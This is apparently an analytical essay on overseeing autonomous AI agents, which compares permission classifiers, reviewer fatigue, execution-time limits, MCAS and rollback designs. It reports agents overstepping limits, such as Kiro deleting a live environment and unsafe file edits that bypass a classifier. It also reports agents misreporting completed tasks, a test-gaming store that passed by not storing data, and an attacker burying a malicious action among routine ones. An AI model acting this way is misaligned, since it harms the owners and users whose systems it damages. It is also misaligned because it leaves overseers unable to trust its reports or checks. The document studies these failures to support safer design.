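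The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the request, and auto mode let 115 of those (81%) through, partly because some were never sent to its classifier. The agent often could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored object, so it edited the file that listed the jobs or objects instead. It was not trying to evade the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to project files without review, so all 51 unsafe edits passed. The designers had assumed that dangerous actions would not be made through file edits.

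The classifier did badly even on the actions it reviewed. It allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. When requests involved important systems, it caught more unsafe actions but also blocked more than a third of the safe ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of its tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from ordinary work that had gone wrong by accident. They ran each request once with one model, on the version of auto mode available in April 2026. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, and it agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. Their figures are a poor guide to how often auto mode fails in practice, but they show that it fails badly on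 one kind of task.

Restart tasks are common in operations work. One of the test's examples is "Restart the unhealthy service", which an engineer might well tell an operations agent to do. In these tasks, auto mode blocked 13 of 40 safe actions and one of four unsafe ones, though four is too few to estimate a rate.

Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same actions, so they can't show that a human would have caught more. But there is still a reason to ask the person who wrote the request, because she knows what she meant, as the users of Horvitz's calendar program did. She may not recognise a dangerous command after fifty prompts, but she can say whether "the stale jobs" included her colleague's. A short question about her intentions can supply information the classifier lacks, whereas she often doesn't know enough to judge a line of code she is asked to approve.

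### Whether more requests can make a system less safe

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, a system could become less safe by asking more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this. Software gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and asks a person about every action that reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions run without review, while a low threshold means the software asks about nearly everything and a tired reviewer approves dangerous actions along with the rest.

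Turan assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests she can handle before she tires. If C is 25, she is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and from the 65th onward catches only one in five.

He applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With C at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the software asked about every action, and 42% got through when it asked about only the riskiest 64%. With C at 50, the best policy was to ask about 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the software asked about everything.

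An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. In the simulation, a system that requested approval for 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A system that requested approval for 26% stayed safe until the attacker had added roughly 100.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the formula, which he did not fit to data from real people. The formula assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh. Their catch rate later fell to 5%, which lends his argument some support. If the number of prompts caused the whole drop, a filter that cut a long series of prompts to a handful would raise a reviewer's catch rate from 5% to 17%. She would then stop more dangerous commands overall as long as the filter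 kept at least 30% of them in the handful she saw, which even a mediocre filter could do. But more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands would get through with or without the filter, so adjusting the number of requests isn't enough when a reviewer catches so few to begin with.

Yan's experiment shows that people who receive fewer requests won't necessarily read them more critically. A third group of participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action. Yet they blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, while the group with 18 requests blocked nearly 60%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the software then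 asked them about. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result doesn't refute Turan. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so that feeling didn't indicate how much they had blocked.

Turan also points out that reviewers may not agree on what to stop. Three reviewers sorted his 125 actions into those that were safe, those that needed approval and those the system should block. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This is usually described as moderate. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe.

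All three "reviewers" were a language model that Turan had instructed to play different characters, so the figure doesn't measure agreement among people. The problem is still real, as the telephone call to the airport shows. A catch rate makes sense only if somebody has decided which proposals are wrong. Anthropic avoided the issue by planting commands that were clearly dangerous. Installing an unfamiliar software package is a harder case, because one company would forbid it and another does it every day. The shop's owners would have to decide what their engineers should refuse before they could measure how well the engineers do it.

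### Showing the reviewer what an action will do

Reviewers might also catch more if requests included more information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so. They point out that an approval prompt shows the command but not its effects. A user may approve a routine command to build a program without knowing that it will run a malicious component that reads her private login key. Reading more carefully would not help her, because the prompt doesn't mention the key.

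A reviewer may also need facts from earlier steps that the request doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, and the reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains data she said must not leave the company.

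Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the recipient and the attachment. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether this broke her rule. Every participant judged six harmless and six harmful requests.

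| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence, with the same facts | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Showing the full log cut harmful approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%, though each decision took more than twice as long. Stating the consequence saved about five seconds and seemed to reduce harmful approvals a little further, but that reduction is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. Stating the consequence did not help with harm that depended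 on a chain of several steps, where participants approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

Half of the requests were harmful, a far higher share than reviewers would see in ordinary work. Suppose that ten requests in 1,000 are harmful and that the rates in the table still hold. With the short description, a reviewer would stop between four and five of the ten harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 83 harmless ones. With the consequence screen, she would stop between seven and eight but wrongly refuse about 140. She would therefore refuse nearly twenty more harmless requests for each additional harmful one she stopped. That is worthwhile if the harm is a leaked customer database, but not if it is a misnamed file. The rates probably wouldn't hold, though, because people look less carefully for harmful requests when they seldom see them.

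The consequence screen also depends on the software that writes it. Participants saw correct statements, but a working system has to trace where each file came from. In a separate test, the monitoring software Hossain and colleagues built to do this detected 89.2% of 120 rule-breaking actions. A reviewer would see no warning about the rest, and might trust a reassuring summary more than a bare command. Hossain and colleagues want the next study to show people wrong summaries and count how many they catch. To make checking easier, their screen links each statement to the recorded events behind it and marks where evidence is missing.

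They suggest that the software should block violations it can clearly identify and refer only uncertain cases to a person, with an account of what it could not establish. When they let the monitor block actions by itself, the share of malicious test runs in which one agent did unauthorised harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104.

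### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, rejects the assumption that adding a person makes an unreliable system acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them, which is to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it. He also argues that the policies do harm by giving officials and the public a false sense of security, which leads governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to reject. In his view, the policies also let the agency and the supplier blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

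The evidence from approval prompts fits the first part of Green's argument well. If a company's engineer approved a dangerous command, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the company could point to the click, but it would be little evidence that the engineer had checked the command. Green was writing about governments, whose decisions affect people who can't go elsewhere, but a payment company's customers can't inspect its approval process either.

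He proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that any human oversight it relies on works in practice. The public should then be able to examine and contest that justification. Under this rule, an agency could not answer doubts about a system's accuracy by promising that an official would review each result.

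The best reply is that oversight is poor now but doesn't have to be. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers have designed agents around the agent's own work and neglected the supervisor's. They want developers to add pauses at important points and screens that help supervisors follow what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. They also point out that nobody can test an agent on every sequence of actions it might take, so somebody has to judge some of those actions while it is running. Removing the reviewer would leave those judgements unmade or hand them to a classifier that fails on ambiguous instructions.

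Hossain and colleagues' experiment partly supports this reply. Similar volunteers approved 55% of harmful requests with one screen and 24% with another, so poor results with a bare prompt don't establish a fixed limit on human ability. But the 24% came from sessions of only about twenty minutes in which half the requests were harmful, and we can't assume that a better screen would still work after months of night shifts. Mitchell and colleagues propose their remedies in a position paper and don't test them.

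Green's demand for evidence therefore still stands after the reply, but a company can easily meet part of it. The shop could occasionally replace the text of a real request with a dangerous one that does nothing when approved, as Anthropic did, and count how many its own engineers reject. It should also count the sound repairs they refuse. The shop would then have a catch rate for its act-or-ask rule, measured on the people who will do the reviewing. If they catch one planted deletion in twenty, the owners will know that the approval button is not protecting the order database and that they need another way to stop the agent from deleting it.

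## Limits on what the machine may do alone

If the shop's owners don't want an operations agent to delete orders, they can give it a database account without permission to delete them. The agent may still misread a fault and try to delete an order, but the database will reject the command every time.

That rule limits which actions the agent may take. Owners can also limit several other things, and something outside the agent must enforce each limit.

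| What the owners limit | A rule for the shop | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The agent may restart servers and roll back releases, but not delete records | The rights attached to its account |
| Size of each action | It may divert at most 10% of traffic in one step | The program that routes traffic, which rejects larger figures |
| Repetitions | It may restart a server twice in an hour, then must call an engineer | A counter that the agent cannot reset |
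| Systems touched at once | It may work on one server at a time | A lock that the agent must obtain before it starts |
| Conditions for acting | It may change the database only if a backup less than an hour old exists | A program that looks for the backup before passing on the command |
| Independent confirmation | It may roll back a release only if a separate test purchase also fails | A second measurement that shares no sensor or log with the first |

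The limit on repetitions would catch the restart loop that silences the payment alarm for twenty minutes at a time, because the third attempt within the hour would bring in an engineer. The limit on the number of systems contains the damage from a wrong diagnosis. If the shop has twenty servers and the agent ruins one, the other nineteen keep taking payments.

Every limit also blocks or slows some good repairs. A correct fix would take 80 minutes to reach all twenty servers at four minutes each. A pointless rollback can also satisfy every rule in the table, because the rules limit the damage a repair can do but don't ensure that it is the right repair.

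### Limits and instructions

The owners could instead write "never delete customer records" into the agent's instructions. A language model will usually comply, but its context also includes its own reasoning, and it may delete records if it has concluded that they are only duplicates. Fatmi (2026) argues in *Faramesh* that better prompts and better reasoning only have an effect before the agent issues a command, so they cannot stop a bad command afterwards. A permission classifier falls between an instruction and a built-in limit, because it operates outside the agent and can block a command, but may misjudge it.

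Access rights determine who may act, as Fatmi points out, but not whether a particular action should go ahead now. For example, an account with the right to restart servers can restart all of them at noon on the busiest day of the year. Execution-time authorisation addresses this by checking each action immediately before it runs.

In Fatmi's design, the software first rewrites the proposed action in a standard form, so that two differently worded requests to send the same email count as the same action. It then compares the action with the owners' policy and the current state of the system, and permits it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. A permitted action receives a signed token valid only for that action, and the tool that carries out the work won't act without one. If the check crashes or runs out of time, the action does not run, which engineers call failing closed.

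Fatmi tested a prototype on a single computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a four-minute rollback. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded, and a million copies of one request never caused it to run twice. But he developed the product and devised the attacks himself. In normal running, about 0.07% of attempts also executed without a valid token, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing can bypass the check. He attributes these cases to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose.

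Even a flawless check covers only the actions that pass through it. In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, unsafe file edits never reached the classifier. Similarly, a rule against deletion doesn't protect records that the agent is allowed to overwrite. Fatmi's check also deliberately doesn't assess whether an action is wise, so it can be no better than the policy behind it.

Failing closed is safe only when doing nothing is safe, as it is when the action is deleting records. It would be a poor default for a protective relay, because waiting for confirmation while a power line overheats may let the line burn. The owners have to choose the default separately for each action.

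### How MCAS worked

The flight-control software MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had a limit on the size of each action but lacked several of the other limits. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model had and mounted them higher and further forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) rose too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

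The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the fuselage, but a false reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta with a replacement sensor that was off by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading triggered MCAS, killing 157 people.

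One bad sensor produced so many commands because MCAS could activate again after each correction by the pilots, according to a review by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020). The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing a switch reset the software, and if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

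Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, whatever position it was already in. If the crew undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command, the stabiliser would be five degrees out of place after five commands, even though no single command had exceeded its limit. The movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

The pilots also had switches that disabled the stabiliser motor. A different crew had used them when the same fault appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, and had landed safely. They didn't report it, so the next crew had no warning. The FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work it out. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure but let the aircraft type keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. One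 crew's success was weak evidence that an average crew would cope, particularly when the next crew to face the same fault had died.

Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, not just the software, and thought that removing any of them would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

### How its authority grew

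Boeing first wrote MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for steep angles at low speed. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the software has to move it further. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, reviewed the system in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel described a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one, and asked whether poor communication had kept people from addressing the consequences.

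*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that two senior managers at Boeing approved the low-speed redesign of MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

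Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but much of its case relies on Boeing's own documents. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older model to move to the MAX without simulator training. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told the committee that the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the aeroplane, not the details of its systems. The committee found it hard to say whether Boeing had been deceptive or had shown poor judgement.

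Boeing's staff had noticed the weaknesses one by one. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015, an employee who reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning a badly misplaced stabiliser, but he didn't think this was a safety issue.

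The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents to the FAA about a change that significantly increased MCAS's power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reports from the same investigation that FAA staff who took part in flight tests did know of the change. But the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training, who were responsible for deciding what limits and training the system needed, said they did not.

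### What the FAA required

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020, once Boeing and the airlines had made a series of changes.

| Flaw | Required change |
|---|---|
| A false reading from one sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors and does not act on them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS reactivated after pilots countered it | It may activate once, and cannot do so again until the angle of attack has fallen |
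| Repeated commands could add up | All movement in one episode counts towards a single maximum, and MCAS stops if the stabiliser goes beyond a position that leaves the pilots enough control |
| Pilots had not learned about MCAS, and safety depended on their quick response | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, special training, and software that does not rely on a fast reaction |
| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | The warning works on every aircraft |
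| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The flight computers check each other's commands and shut down wrong ones |
| A repair shop and the airline's mechanics had missed the faulty calibration | An independent check after each sensor repair, and a test of both sensors before the aircraft flew again |

The error in Lion Air's sensor was nearly four times the new 5.5-degree threshold, so comparing the two sensors would have kept MCAS from acting. When the sensors disagree, the software cannot determine which one is wrong, so it switches MCAS off. That default is acceptable because the aircraft seldom enters manoeuvres that require MCAS. The comparison would not help if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount.

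The requirement on reaction times moves much of the burden from the pilots to the design. It also makes a later criticism less damaging. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. If they are right, those tests are poor evidence about pilots, but the cap on the stabiliser's movement applies however quickly the pilots react.

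### Acting only at the last moment

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began putting into service in 2014, has much more power than MCAS because it can take over the whole aircraft. Its main limit is a strict condition on when it may act.

The system combines the F-16's position and speed with a digital terrain map and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. As long as that path clears the ground by a safety margin, the pilot may dive at any angle. When the margin is almost gone, the system performs the manoeuvre itself and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override it or turn it off.

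Its designers required the system first to do no harm, then to avoid impeding the pilot, and only then to prevent a collision. Waiting serves all three aims, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will usually pull up before the system needs to. Waiting also makes the diagnosis more reliable, because a pilot who hasn't pulled up by the last possible moment is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. MCAS, by contrast, acted whenever its sensor reading crossed a threshold, even if the pilots were visibly trying to do the opposite.

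In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a dive at more than 600 knots. His instructor was still shouting over the radio for him to recover when the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft up. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credit it with saving more than ten pilots. Flight recordings make individual cases like this one convincing, since an unconscious pilot could not have saved himself. But a success rate would also have to include the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up needlessly.

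The system's weaknesses follow from what it can measure. It may miss a mast or cable that is not on its map, and it does not detect other aircraft. It cannot protect the pilot if it loses track of its position or if the aircraft is too slow to climb. The original version also needed a digital flight computer, which older F-16s lacked.

### Kiro's deleted environment

Amazon's coding agent Kiro apparently had permission to do something to a live service that its owners would never have wanted. The Financial Times reported the December 2025 incident, citing four unnamed people. In that account, as relayed by Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour disruption followed. One source, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*,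 said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages described by the newspaper "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports the company as saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting AWS entirely false.

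The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources described what Kiro chose to do, while Amazon explained why nothing stopped it and did not deny the deletion. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the agent's role still matters. Rebuilding from nothing is a reasonable repair for an unused test system, and an agent may do the same to a live system if nothing marks it as live. It is not known how often an engineer would make the same choice, and Amazon has published no comparison.

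Amazon says it added "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to live production systems. A second engineer may well notice that a role grants too much access. But the review governs who may act, and on its own it would not stop someone with properly approved access from letting an agent delete the wrong thing. A rule that no single command may delete a live environment would prevent that, and Amazon has not said whether it adopted one.

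A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that a company briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the FT, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing this requirement. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. But Fortune (2026) notes that CNBC had also seen the internal documents that originally cited AI-assisted changes.

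In the one case Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The tool could not execute changes itself, so restricting its permissions would not have helped. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's mistake have "broader impact than it should have". A limit on how many systems one change can reach works the same way whether a person or a machine makes the change.

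### When permitted steps add up

Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose a shop has 100 servers and lets its agent take ten out of service for repair each hour. If none of the repairs work, half the servers will be gone after five hours, even though the agent has followed the rule. A rule that 80 servers must always be running would stop it after two hours. The FAA set a similar limit on the total when it required MCAS to stop at a certain stabiliser position, in addition to capping each command.

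The figure from which changes are measured also matters. If the agent may raise the alarm threshold for failed payments by no more than a tenth at a time, 32 increases of that size will take it from 0.5% to above 10%. The owners can prevent this by measuring every change from the figure they originally set instead of the latest one. The old MCAS had a comparable flaw, because it started afresh each time the trim switch was released.

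Several agents can together break a limit that none of them would break alone. For example, if three agents each count 85 working servers and each removes five at the same moment, only 70 remain. To prevent this, the agents need to take turns reserving servers from a shared count before they act. Fatmi's safeguard against running the same request twice would not prevent this, because the three requests are different.

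Different actions can also combine badly. The shop might let its agent delete old backups to free disk space and rebuild the database from the newest backup. If the newest backup is corrupt, the agent can use an older one, unless it has just deleted them all. The check before a rebuild should therefore confirm that another usable copy exists, whatever the agent did earlier. Some forbidden results are harder to test for, such as the leak in Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, where each step looked ordinary.

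Regulators can also overlook how changes add up. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and the rules for modified designs focus on the changed parts and the areas they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed those rules, and that they worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects. It recommended that regulators evaluate every change in terms of the whole aircraft, including its crew. When the shop's owners next extend the agent's permissions, they could likewise work out what it could do with all of them together.

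## Checking and undoing a repair

After the shop's agent rolls back the faulty release, somebody has to find out whether the rollback worked. A good check establishes that the symptom and its cause are both gone, that nothing else broke, and that the result will last.

Before the repair, 8% of payments were failing. If that were still true, a run of 36 successful payments would occur less than 5% of the time, so at ten payments a minute the engineers can rule out that failure rate within four minutes. Showing that the rate is back below the 0.5% target would take 598 payments, or about an hour, even if none failed.

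Restarting the servers would also make payments recover for a while, so to check the cause, the engineers have to look at the number of open database connections, which should stop climbing while customers keep buying. The stray connections took twenty minutes to use up the database's limit, so a check after five minutes would pass whether or not the leak was still there. The check has to run for longer than the fault takes to appear, preferably through the evening rush. The engineers should also test whatever else the release contained, because the rollback removed that too.

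### Who should judge the repair

The agent that made the repair will tend to check whatever it diagnosed as the cause. If it wrongly blamed a network rule, it may confirm that the rule is gone and check nothing else.

An agent may also fail to keep track of what it has done. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine recent models simulated business tasks, such as billing customers, and made some of their requests fail in misleading ways. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had carried out an action twice.

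A separate test helps only if it measures what people want. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe asking an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name. The agent's version ran six times faster and passed every correctness test. But the tests used predictable values, which the program regenerated on demand without storing anything.

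Krentsel and colleagues identify two gaps there. The written requirements omitted the rule that a store must keep what its users put in, which they call a requirement gap, and the test data was more predictable than real data, which is a model gap. Fixing one would not have fixed the other. They argue that nobody can prove both gaps closed in a changing world, and that a second agent reviewing the work may miss the same things if it uses the same incomplete requirements. The shop could therefore also check evidence from outside the agent's own tests, such as whether the bank's records match the orders.

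### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

By the time even a good check shows that a repair has failed, the repair may have made things worse. The research agent Stratus, also tested in SREGym, is designed to reverse such repairs before it tries anything else. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this rule "transactional no-regression" in *STRATUS*. In databases, a transaction is a group of steps that takes effect either as a whole or not at all.

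The rule needs a number for how bad the system's condition is:

µ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service targets and L the number of unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Before a repair, Stratus records the system's state and its severity, µ. It runs the repair's commands and measures severity again. If severity is the same or lower, Stratus keeps the changes. If it is higher, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest, until the system is back in the recorded state. Suppose all the weights are one and the shop has four alerts, three broken targets and three unhealthy servers, so µ is 10. Stratus would undo a repair that ended at 12 and keep one that ended at 7. After keeping that repair, it would undo the next one unless it ended at 7 or below.

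The guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that an undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that no repair exceeds a fixed number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20. The proof covers three cases: reading logs changes nothing, a repair that Stratus keeps leaves the system no worse than before, and a repair that it undoes leaves the system as it was. The severity after any number of attempts is therefore no higher than when Stratus first detected the failure.

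To make the second assumption hold, Stratus rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The rule applies only to the final result of a repair because some good repairs temporarily make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. A rule that stopped any repair when severity first rose would forbid this one. The rule also doesn't require the repair to fix the fault, because nobody could guarantee that when the diagnosis may be wrong. Under this rule, the agent can be wrong several times without the damage accumulating.

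Chen and colleagues measured the benefit by removing parts of the system. They used GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab problems solved (of 13) | ITBench problems solved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, Stratus solved seven more problems when it undid a failed repair before trying again, but only one more when it retried without undoing. Undo made no difference on ITBench. Eight of the ITBench problems went away when Stratus restarted the affected programs, so there was little damage to reverse. Undo therefore seems to matter most when faults survive a restart and failed repairs do harm, but the evidence is a difference of six problems, measured with a model that is now old.

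Stratus combines three checks to decide when to stop: whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed and whether the system's components are running. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. Every component appeared healthy, so Stratus would have stopped too early if it had used only the component check. But 115 of 117 simulated requests failed, so it kept looking, installed the right program and then saw no errors in 120 requests.

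### What the guarantee leaves out

The rule doesn't cover harm during an attempt. In another of the paper's examples, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call this path "hidden" because the other agents don't see it. Customers would, though, and the cap of 20 commands doesn't limit how long they wait.

Harm that µ leaves out doesn't count either. A repair that clears two alerts and loses 300 orders is an improvement by this measure unless the loss sets off an alert. The weights also determine trade-offs between people. With equal weights, Stratus would keep a repair that cleared three alerts and broke one service target, even if that target was the one that mattered to customers. So the shop's owners should choose the weights themselves.

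The proof also assumes that nothing but the agents changes the system. In a real service, a fault can spread while the agent is only reading logs. The severity may rise for an unrelated reason during a sound repair, and Stratus would undo the repair.

Other people and programs may be making changes too. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that work on the same virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, without ever detecting each other. One is trying to delete the machine permanently, and the other is trying to delete it and build a replacement. The result depends on which acts first. If the replacing agent does, the deleting agent's command fails, and it keeps retrying until it destroys the replacement. If the deleting agent does, the replacing agent rebuilds the machine that was supposed to stay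 deleted.

A single lock on the whole system would prevent the collision, but it would make unrelated repairs wait. Li, Liu and colleagues are building a layer that compares each request with other pending changes before the request reaches the cloud provider. The layer shows an agent which changes conflict with its own. An owner would still have to decide which agent's change takes priority.

### Rollback, compensation and harm that stays done

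Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to undo an action perfectly when it affects something outside the system. A rollback works on things the owners fully control, such as a software version or a configuration file. If a shop's agent charges a customer twice, the shop can't restore the customer's earlier bank balance and can only send a refund.

A refund is compensation, a new action meant to offset an earlier one. It may take days, and by then the customer may have paid an overdraft fee because of the second charge. Li's test counts such a case as a failure even if the agent corrects it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". An owner who records refunded mistakes as successful undos will underestimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

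Some harms can't be adequately compensated. If a shop's agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the shop can warn its customers, but it can't make the stranger forget the list. If a patient misses a dose of medicine, the hospital can give her the next one, but it can't give her back the hours of treatment she missed. Checking actions like these is most useful beforehand, because a later check can only limit further harm.

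Compensation also requires the agent to know which of its actions took effect, and agents are often bad at this. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies agents that write short programs to make several changes at once, such as adding an item to a basket, creating an address and placing an order. If the program fails at the third change, the first two remain. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again.

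They replayed 200 recorded failures from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and compared the databases before and after. The comparison showed that 145 programs had taken partial effect, and they could judge the recovery in 143 of those. The agent did further harm in 30, an estimated rate of 24.6% when the sample is weighted to match the full collection (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In 20 of the 30, the agent repeated an action. In four it destroyed something, such as by emptying a basket the user had filled earlier, and in six it made some other wrong change, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30, the harm was still there when the agent finished.

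Most of these cases came from a shopping app and from older or smaller models, so the rate doesn't apply to today's operations agents. Some of the wrong orders may have been ordinary planning mistakes. But the failures arose naturally from the agents' own code, and a monitor that checked only for repeated calls found 41% of all the harmful recoveries in the sample, because it can't detect a deletion or a wrong order that happens only once.

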